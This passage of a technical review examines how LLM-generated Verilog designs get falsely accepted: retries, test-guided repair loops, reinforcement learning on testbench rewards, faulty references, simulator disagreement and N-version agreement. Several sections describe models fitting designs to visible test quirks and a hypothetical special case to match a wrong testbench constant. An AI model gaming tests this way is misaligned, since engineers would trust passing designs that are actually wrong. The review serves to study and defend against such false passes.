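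**When candidates share a mistake.** The 88% figure depends on the attempts being independent. If a model misreads the specification the same way every time, its 20 designs may all have the same fault, and a testbench with a fixed seed will accept all of them or none. Here are three ways for wrong candidates on unsolvable tasks to have a 10% chance of passing on average:

| How the 10% arises | Chance of a false pass in 20 attempts |
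|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 88% |
| 20% on half of the tasks, 0% on the others | 49% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, 0% on the others | 10% |

Shared mistakes therefore make retries less dangerous but also less useful. In Iyengar's example, a model solves an average maths problem 27% of the time. Ten independent attempts would solve 96% of the problems, but the measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice. In the last row of the table, all 20 candidates for a task can pass and be wrong, so an engineer can't take their agreement as a sign that they are correct.

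### Repairing a design from test feedback

Suppose a model's first attempt at the tick counter has an 8-bit register. A test that runs for 4,000 cycles without a reset reports that the output was 0 when it should have been 256. The model widens the register to 16 bits, the test passes, and the repair is finished. The circuit is better, but it still fails after 65,536 ticks, and the test is too short to reveal that.

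The model used the feedback to find and fix a real fault, which is not cheating. But feedback can reveal only faults that the testbench detects, so any faults left when the repairs end are ones that the testbench misses.

HORIZON, the system that passed nearly everything on ChipBench and nine CVDP categories, uses the benchmark's own tests both to repair a design and to decide when it is finished. In each round, an agent edits the design, runs the tests, and reads the simulator messages and failure traces. On CVDP's code-completion tasks, 3.2% of the designs passed after the first round, and it took 82 rounds for all of them to pass. If a wrong design had a 1% chance of passing the tests in each round, the chance of one passing at some point in 82 independent rounds would be about 56%. Real rounds are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how much a long repair process can raise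 the risk of accepting a wrong design.

Yu and colleagues, who built HORIZON, warn that a pass may mean only that a design satisfies "the visible harness". An agent that reads the failure traces may fit its design to those failures or to quirks of the tests, and the design could still violate the specification under other reasonable tests. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of HORIZON's passing designs are wrong. ChipArc also repairs designs against the official tests, and Wang and colleagues found that at least 7% of its passing CVDP designs were wrong. But they didn't audit a comparable set of unrepaired designs, so we can't tell from their figure how much the repairs contributed to the errors.

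A model asked to repair a faulty design may in effect write a new one, so a successful repair may need to be counted as another attempt at passing the tests. In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) collected 274 model-written designs that compiled but failed their tests. They asked six models to fix the designs, then asked the same models to write new ones from the specification alone. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 52% of the time with the faulty code and 70% without it. Three of the six models did better without the faulty code and three did worse.

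### AutoVeriFix: better tests, fewer wrong passes

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVeriFix*, measured how many designs were still wrong after passing the tests that had guided their repair. Their system generates its own tests:

1. A language model reads the specification and writes a Python program that behaves like the circuit, along with some test inputs.
2. The system measures how much of the Python program those inputs run. If line coverage is below 85%, it shows the model which lines and branches the inputs missed and asks for more inputs.
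3. Another model writes the Verilog, and the system compares its outputs with those of the Python program.
4. If they differ, the model gets the mismatches and revises the Verilog.

The researchers then ran the benchmarks' final evaluation on the designs that had passed, and repeated the experiment without the coverage feedback in step 2:

| Model | Passing designs that were wrong, no coverage feedback | With coverage feedback |
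|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 30% | Below 12% |
| GPT-4 | 22 to 29% | Below 9% |

The figures Tan and colleagues call false positive rates are the share of passing designs that are wrong. The formula above gives this share, which differs from $m$, the chance that a wrong design passes. With GPT-4 on RTLLM v2.0, the share fell from 28.4% to 7.6%. If the share of correct candidates stayed the same, $m$ fell by a factor of nearly five.

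High coverage doesn't guarantee a good test, but coverage feedback was useful here. A language model's first set of inputs often misses whole branches, and a coverage report reveals them. In one example, the inputs 1, 1, 0 covered 60% of a four-state machine's Python code and missed many of its transitions.

The remaining error rates probably understate the true ones, though. Tan and colleagues don't report any proofs, so an incorrect design that passes both their tests and the final evaluation counts as correct. The formal check by Jin and colleagues suggests this could happen often on RTLLM v2.0, where up to 44% of an older GPT-4 model's passing designs didn't match the reference.

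More coverage also can't fix a wrong Python program, and 6% of the Python programs on RTLLM v2.0 were wrong. When the Python program is wrong and the Verilog is right, the repair loop may change the Verilog until it is wrong too. Some of the remaining 7.6% could have come about this way.

### Using the test result as a reward

Test results can also change the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several designs for one task, a program gives each design a reward, and training makes the model more likely to write the designs that got higher rewards. Zhu and colleagues trained CodeV-R1 this way, with a reward of 1 for a properly formatted answer whose design passed their random simulation and 0 for anything else.

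Their method compares each design with the others in its group. If design $i$ gets the reward $R_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Suppose three designs in a group of eight pass the test, but only two of them are correct. All three get a weight of about +1.29, and the five failures get −0.77. Training then makes the wrong design more likely by the same amount as the correct ones.

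A false pass does more damage on a harder task. If all eight designs are wrong and the testbench rejects them all, the method skips the task because the rewards are identical. But if the testbench accepts one of them, that design gets a weight of +2.65, twice as much as before. The method therefore pushes the model hardest towards a wrong design when none of the model's designs are correct.

Over many tasks, correct designs can still win out. A correct design earns an average reward of $1-r$, where $r$ is the false-reject rate, and a wrong one earns $m$. The difference is

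$$1 - m - r,$$

and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that errors in the reward shrink the learning signal by this factor if they depend only on whether the answer is correct. For CodeV-R1's testbench, which caught 65% of injected errors, the factor is about 0.65. For the testbenches that DeepSeek-V3 wrote, it is about 0.32.

Training can tolerate a considerable amount of random error in the test results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on Python problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. When they reversed up to 20% of the groups, the average final score stayed within one percentage point of the score from normal training, although the uncertainty range includes a loss of more than four points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

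But a testbench that never applies the input that exposes a fault will accept that fault every time, so these errors don't average out as random errors would. Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots like this.

### What training studies have measured

No published study seems to isolate how a testbench reward affects the share of Verilog designs that are provably correct. Such a study would have to train the same model twice, once with a testbench as the reward and once with an equivalence check, then compare the shares of designs that pass the testbench and the shares that are proved correct.

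Reinforcement learning raised CodeV-R1's pass@1 from 57.2% to 68.0% on RTLLM v2 and from 65.2% to 68.8% on VerilogEval v2. These benchmarks have their own testbenches, so the model didn't just adapt to the tests it had trained on. But Zhu and colleagues didn't check the passing designs by proof, so some of the gain could come from wrong designs that pass both the training tests and the benchmark testbenches. Other projects also train on simulation results. *ChipSeek* (2025) rewards a design for correct function only if it passes every test case, and *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) compares designs with a reference on random inputs to decide which ones the model should prefer.

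*EARL* (Shi and Gao, 2025) used an equivalence check as the reward instead. A design gets the highest reward if `eqy`, a tool from the makers of Yosys, finds it equivalent to the reference, and slightly less if it comes close. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 68.9% pass@5 on RTLLM v1.1, higher than the other models compared. However, Shi and Gao scored it only with testbenches and didn't train a matching model on a simulation reward for comparison.

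The VeriThoughts training experiment doesn't settle the question either, because Yubeaton and colleagues trained on fixed examples and not on rewards.

The closest experiment is on Python. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 programming tasks with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang kept everything else the same and repeated the training with five random seeds.

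The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, though, the model trained on the stronger tests was only 0.20 points better than the one trained on the weak tests, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that the stronger tests rejected, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of these were wrong. The rate of false passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained model made the same mistakes. Training on the weak tests seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more common.

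This result is encouraging for testbench rewards, but it comes from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for only 400 steps. Zhang also cites experiments on arithmetic in which systematic false passes, unlike random ones, could make training collapse. With longer training, a model might also learn to exploit flaws in the test. The experiment shows that the reward is a poor measure of progress, since most of an 8-point difference in reward can disappear on a better test.

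### Holding something back for the final check

The simplest remedy is to keep some tests out of the process. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026) describes a system that repairs and selects designs with tests it generates from the specification. The official testbench runs only after the system has made its final choice. Yu and colleagues recommend a similar separation for future benchmarks, which would give detailed feedback during repair but score designs with hidden randomised tests, independent references or equivalence checks.

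A held-out test helps most if it misses different faults from the first test. Of 100 candidates with $c$ = 5% and $m$ = 10%, an average of 5 correct designs and 9.5 wrong ones pass the first test. If a tenth of those wrong designs also pass the held-out test, about 16% of the designs that pass both are wrong. If the held-out test resembles the first and half of the wrong designs pass it too, the share is about 49%.

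If engineers send a design back for repair each time it fails a held-out test, that test becomes part of the feedback, even if the model sees only "pass" or "fail". They then need another test for the final check.

Running a design under new seeds helps only with faults that the testbench's random inputs can expose, and only if the design must pass under every seed. The faulty stopwatch from the ChipArc audit passes about 48% of the time, so requiring it to pass five runs would almost always catch it. But if a system retries it under a new seed after each failure, the stopwatch has a 96% chance of passing at least once in five runs.

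**A different kind of check.** Engineers can repair a design with simulation and judge it by an equivalence check, but the two methods must follow the same rules. Zhu and Ranawat had GPT-5.5 repair faulty designs, once with only a diagnostic message and once with the specification as well. They then scored the same repairs in several ways:

| Final check | Correct out of 79, diagnostic only | Correct out of 79, with specification |
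|---|---|---|
| Simulation of 200 cycles | 60 | 51 |
| The same simulation, ignoring the first cycle | 72 | 78 |
| Equivalence check | 71 | 78 |

With the specification, the repairs scored worse in the full simulation but better in the equivalence check. Almost all of the disagreement came from how the two checks handled reset and the first cycle, and the simulation rejected 39 repairs that the solver proved correct. A drop in score under a different check can therefore come from different rules rather than overfitting. The comparison leaves out six cases that the equivalence check couldn't decide.

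**Proof as the selector or the reward.** If a sound equivalence check chooses between candidates, $m$ is zero, and no number of retries will let through a design that differs from the reference. If the solver can't decide a correct design, that only means another attempt. In training, the same design gets no reward, so the model may learn to avoid circuits that are hard to prove, such as unusual multipliers. A check with no false passes that fails to prove 30% of correct designs has a learning factor of 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.65 for CodeV-R1's simulation. Simulation is also fast. CodeV-R1 can test 15 designs a second with 32 testbenches running in parallel, while a solver may need much longer for a single hard circuit.

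Equivalence rewards have had mixed results in neighbouring fields. The model in *SAT-RL* (2026) translates logic puzzles into formulas for a solver, and part of its reward depends on whether each formula is equivalent to the right one. Without that part, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and only 80.6% of the solver calls used an equivalent formula. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) tests an equivalence reward for models that write hardware assertions. The reward separated correct assertions from altered ones much better than checking them on a single design did, but reinforcement learning with it didn't improve the strict scores on new problems.

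A reliable reward also doesn't guarantee that the model will do well on new tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used the proof checker of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, as the reward. By the end of training, the average reward had risen to 0.752 on the training tasks but fallen to 0.539 on the validation tasks.

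## When the specification, the reference or the checker is wrong

Every test or equivalence check needs a source of right answers, such as a reference design, a list of expected values or a set of formal properties. Software testers call this source an oracle, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one the oracle problem.

More thorough checking doesn't fix a bad oracle. Suppose a benchmark author writes the reference for the 16-bit absolute value circuit and forgets the special case for −32,768. A candidate with the same omission passes an exhaustive test of all 65,536 inputs, and a solver will prove it equivalent to the reference. A candidate that correctly outputs 32,767 for that input fails both checks, though a weaker testbench that omits −32,768 would accept it.

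### Specifications with more than one reading

If a specification leaves something open, two designs can both follow it and still behave differently. *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* gives an example in which several designs generated from one vague prompt all look consistent with it but produce conflicting outputs on the same inputs.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, looked for such problems in existing benchmarks. They ran several models, collected the tasks that most of them failed, and had an AI agent compare the generated code with the description and the reference. Some descriptions don't specify whether reset is synchronous, so a model has to guess. Others omit the testbench's requirement that an output start at 0. In one VerilogEval task, the input bits are numbered `x[4:1]` in the description and `x[3:0]` in the reference,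 so `x[1]` is the lowest bit in the description but the second lowest in the reference.

A formal specification removes the ambiguity, but the translation from English can still be wrong. In *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026), a language model first turns the English into a formal contract, then develops the design in small steps, each of which the proof checker Dafny has to verify. The finished design provably meets the contract. A separate "semantic judge" checks whether the contract matches the English, but does not guarantee that it does.

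Li and colleagues' main example is a circuit that computes the greatest common divisor (GCD) of the numbers in two registers. The contract requires that the GCD of the two registers never changes. A circuit that never changes either register meets this requirement but computes nothing. To keep the example short, they left out the requirement that the registers eventually become equal, which they prove separately. An engineer who forgot that requirement could validly prove that a useless circuit meets its contract.

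### Faulty references and impossible tasks

*EvolVE* (2026) reports that VerilogEval v2 contains inaccurate descriptions and logical inconsistencies in some reference designs, and that these often caused correct designs to fail. The researchers revised the benchmark with experienced chip engineers. Some references relied on `initial` blocks, which set a register's starting value in simulation, so the engineers gave those tasks an explicit reset and updated the descriptions to match.

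In other tasks, the testbench contradicts the specification. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that failed only six tasks on VerilogEval v2 and RTLLM v2.0 combined, and attributes three of those failures to the benchmarks. The testbench for a divider requires a signal called `res_ready` that the specification never mentions. Another testbench connects two outputs that its reference module doesn't have, so the simulation stops before it tests anything.

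For these two tasks, a testbench that the system generated from the specification accepted the designs that the official testbench rejected. This is weak evidence by itself, because the same system wrote both the designs and the testbench that accepted them. The missing signal and the undeclared outputs are stronger evidence, because anyone can check them.

A design must include unrequested behaviour to pass the official divider test. A model could have memorised this behaviour from a published solution or learned it from the test's error messages during repair. The benchmark counts the design as a success in either case.

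Benchmark authors know that some faulty tasks remain. Pinckney and colleagues used a language model to score CVDP's prompts for ambiguity and consistency, but still warn that errors may limit the highest achievable score. The ChipArc audit by Wang and colleagues left out two ChipBench tasks because their files were faulty, and found CVDP testbenches that can't report a failure.

### A correct counter and a wrong testbench

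In *VHDLSuite*, Shen, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to convert the VerilogEval and RTLLM benchmarks from Verilog into VHDL, the other main hardware description language. For each task, the model translated both the design and its testbench, and a simulator ran the two translations together. If there were errors, the model received them and tried again.

One task was a 64-bit Johnson counter. At each clock tick, the register shifts right by one place, and the opposite of the bit that drops off enters on the left. A 4-bit version goes through 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111, 0111 and so on. After 20 ticks, the 64-bit counter should have its leftmost 20 bits on, which is FFFFF00000000000 in hexadecimal.

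The task took four rounds:

| Round | Change to the testbench | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First version | 4 of 136 samples |
| 2 | Removed extra waits that made it sample at the wrong clock edge | 1 of 132 |
| 3 | Reworded some comments | 1 of 132 |
| 4 | Corrected the expected value after 20 ticks | 0 of 132 |

The counter's logic was correct from the start and never changed. The model had miscalculated one expected value, and the design passed all 132 samples once the model corrected that constant.

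The error messages reported only a mismatch, so the model could have changed the counter instead, for example by adding a special case that outputs the wrong constant after 20 ticks. The simulator would then have reported 132 matching samples, and the task would have entered the benchmark with a faulty counter that matched its faulty testbench. Every correct counter that other models wrote later would have failed.

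The fault could also have reached the specification. Shen and colleagues have a model write the final prompt from the original description and the VHDL design that passed, so the model might have described the special case as a requirement.

Shen and colleagues tested seven models on the 206 finished tasks and found eight tasks that no model solved. They inspected these eight and traced the failures to the translated prompts. Some prompts replaced a state diagram or timing chart with prose that omitted essential details, and others described ports or control signals incorrectly.

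Shen and colleagues suggest having the testbench compute its expected values with a short algorithm instead of listing constants. This would have helped with the Johnson counter, whose rule fits in one line. It helps less with a complicated state machine, where the algorithm would be about as hard to write as the design.

### When simulators disagree

A test's verdict also depends on the simulator, even when the design and testbench are correct. In *GI-RTL-Fuzz*, Zheng, Qu and Lyu (2026) had GPT-4 write modules that use rare SystemVerilog features, then simulated each module on the same inputs in Icarus Verilog, Verilator and ModelSim. They found 16 simulator bugs, 15 of them previously unknown.

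Most of these bugs cause a simulator to accept illegal code, reject legal code or omit a warning. Three are more serious because the simulator silently computes the wrong result, and all three are in Verilator. One affects code like this:

```verilog
always_comb begin
  result = a + accum;
  accum  = b;
end
```

The language standard requires the two lines to take effect in order, so `result` should use the old value of `accum`, but Verilator computed `a + b`.

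In the most productive setting, 806 modules were usable, and the simulators produced different outputs for 41 of them, or about 5%. When GPT-4 wrote modules without being steered towards rare features, the outputs differed for 23 out of 862, or just under 3%. The rate is probably lower still for ordinary designs, since GPT-4 was told to write complicated code in both settings.

Some of these differences aren't bugs at all, because the standard lets simulators choose the order of certain events. Zheng and colleagues give an example that works like this one:

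```verilog
assign at_limit = (n == 255);
always @(posedge clk) n = n + 1;
always @(posedge clk) if (at_limit) seen = 1;
```

Suppose `n` is 254 at a rising clock edge. If the simulator runs the last line first, `at_limit` is still 0 and `seen` stays off until the next rising edge. If it updates `n` and `at_limit` first, `seen` comes on immediately. Both results are legal, so a design like this could pass in one simulator and fail in another. A synthesis tool would normally build registers that read the values from before the clock edge, so on the chip `seen` would come on at the later edge.

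Unknown values are another source of disagreement. In a simulator that starts registers at X (unknown), a counter with no reset stays at X, because adding 1 to X gives X, and VerilogEval's checker rejects it. The same counter works in a simulator that starts registers at 0. Zheng and colleagues didn't count a definite value against an unknown one as a mismatch, so their 41 cases leave out this kind of disagreement.

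Solvers and simulators also treat starting values differently. *LiveVerilogEval* (Young, Yu and colleagues, 2026) judged a model's answers to VerilogEval v2 with both the official testbenches and an equivalence check in Yosys. The two methods gave the same verdict 93.6% of the time. When a design passed the equivalence check but failed the testbench, it was usually because Yosys doesn't check whether registers have been initialised. When a design passed only the testbench, it was often because the testbench had missed a rare case.

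### Does the question describe the design?

Young and colleagues wanted a benchmark that models couldn't have memorised, so they worked backwards from designs to questions:

1. A language model proposes ten changes to an existing design, and the system applies four of them to get four new designs.
2. A model writes three questions for each new design.
3. A model answers each question ten times. It also sees the original design and a description of the change.
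4. Yosys compares each answer with the new design for up to 60 seconds.

A model should reproduce the design more often from an accurate question than from an inaccurate one. If none of the answers match the design, the question probably describes a different circuit.

The paper is less clear about which questions it keeps. Its introduction describes comparing success rates for correct and incorrect questions, but the detailed procedure rejects a question if all ten answers match the design. Perhaps the researchers wanted to exclude questions that the extra context made too easy. The process turned 206 original problems into 73 questions about variants of 23 designs.

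An answer counts as correct unless Yosys finds a difference within 60 seconds, so a hard circuit can pass because the solver ran out of time. The method also favours questions that current models can already answer, as Young and colleagues acknowledge.

DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote most of the questions and also answered them. If it wrote an ambiguous sentence, it would probably interpret the sentence the same way when answering, and the answers would match. A person or another model might interpret it differently.

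### One author for everything

The same thing can happen when one model writes a design, its reference and its tests. Suppose the model misreads the specification for the detector of two consecutive 1s and writes all three as if the detector should start over after each pair. The design then passes every test, and a solver proves that it matches the reference.

A second author helps less if both authors tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each misreads 10% of specifications. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same specification only 1% of the time, and even then they may misread it differently. If one model writes everything and repeats its mistakes, the figure is 10%.

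Engineers had debated this long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and their majority output is used. Some supporters also proposed testing two versions against each other on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever the two agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand.

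### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

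The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a 28th program, which they had already tested heavily. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as the 127 or so expected from their separate failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

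About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Some parts of the problem were hard, and people got them wrong in similar ways. In the researchers' opinion, none of the common faults came from an unclear specification.

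Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the programming process had been too casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much variety. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The six-program study hadn't tested whether programs failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for variety than Knight and Leveson's six-page specification. A later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, also rejected independence, and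 one of the critics had taken part in it.

Knight and Leveson's reply to their critics is convincing on the statistics. The critics could still be right that a more careful process would reduce failures shared by several versions, but nobody had tested this in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers shouldn't calculate the reliability of N-version programming as if failures were independent, not that the technique was useless.

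### The same experiment with AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent program, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those did not fail on any of a million inputs.

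At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 such inputs expected if failures were independent. Many programs that had to find the smallest circle containing three points instead computed the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

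Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, presumably because at least two of their members shared a mistake.

The oracle problem affects this experiment too. Two parts of the specification allow an angle to be calculated in either of two ways, which can give different answers in extremely close cases. Ron and colleagues' reference uses one of them, so a program that uses the other counts as wrong.

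### What agreement between designs can show

An engineer with no reference can still generate several designs and have a solver compare them. If the specification determines every output, two designs whose outputs differ can't both be correct. If the designs agree, they may all be correct or may all share a mistake.

Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, measured how often agreeing designs are correct. They had four models from different families write five designs each for CVDP tasks and used a commercial equivalence checker to group the designs that it could prove identical. They then looked at how many of the four families had a design in the largest group:

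| Families in the largest group | Tasks accepted, out of 70 | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 19 | 18 | 95% |
| At least three | 23 | 20 | 87% |
| At least two | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| Any number | 70 | 44 | 63% |

Agreement among all four families is good evidence that a design is correct, but it occurred on only 27% of the tasks. On the other 51 tasks, the largest group was correct 26 times, so a lack of agreement is weak evidence of whether that group is wrong. Because only 19 tasks were accepted, the true share of accepted designs that are correct could be anywhere from 75 to 99%.

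Simulation gave much less reliable results than proof. When Alvanaki and colleagues grouped the same designs by their behaviour on a model-written testbench, the share correct when four families agreed ranged from 43 to 84%, depending on which model wrote the testbench. For one encoder, Claude's tests put four faulty designs in the same group as sixteen correct ones because none of the test inputs distinguished them.

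"Correct" in this study means the designs passed CVDP's testbenches, which the ChipArc audit found to accept some wrong designs. If all four models made a mistake that the testbench missed, the task would count as a success for the method. The 95% may therefore be too high.

*Ask the model k times* (Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), a research proposal, reports a smaller trial with a stricter standard. One small model wrote eight designs for each VerilogEval problem, and a solver compared the designs with each other and with the reference. All eight designs were equivalent on 47 of 110 problems. They were correct on 44 of these and wrong on three. With so few cases, the share of agreeing sets that are wrong could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%.

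In one of the three, the specification required a circuit that processes a number of any length one bit at a time. All eight designs stored the number in a 32-bit register instead.

Using different models doesn't always prevent shared mistakes. Khosh Solat and colleagues also examined designs for ReLU, a function that should output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Of 23 failed designs that compiled, from nine models including GPT-4o and Llama, 22 computed the same wrong function. They contained a line like this:

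```verilog
assign out = (in_0 > 16'd0) ? in_0 : 16'd0;
```

In Verilog, `16'd0` is unsigned, so the comparison treats `in_0` as unsigned too. Negative inputs are then read as large positive numbers, and the circuit passes them through unchanged. Replacing `16'd0` with `0` in the comparison fixes this. The specification was one sentence long and didn't mention signed numbers.

When designs disagree, the solver's counterexample can show what the specification left out. *SpecLens* (2026) uses differences between generated designs to find ambiguous parts of a specification and add constraints that settle them. *VClare* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) can instead ask an engineer. It groups designs by their simulation results, finds the first test on which the two leading groups differ, and asks which output is right.

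For the detector of two consecutive 1s, the engineer would see the input 1, 1, 1 and decide whether the last output should be 1 or 0. This takes much less work than writing a reference. But it works only if at least one design behaves differently from the others, so the engineer would never have been asked about the eight designs with the 32-bit register.
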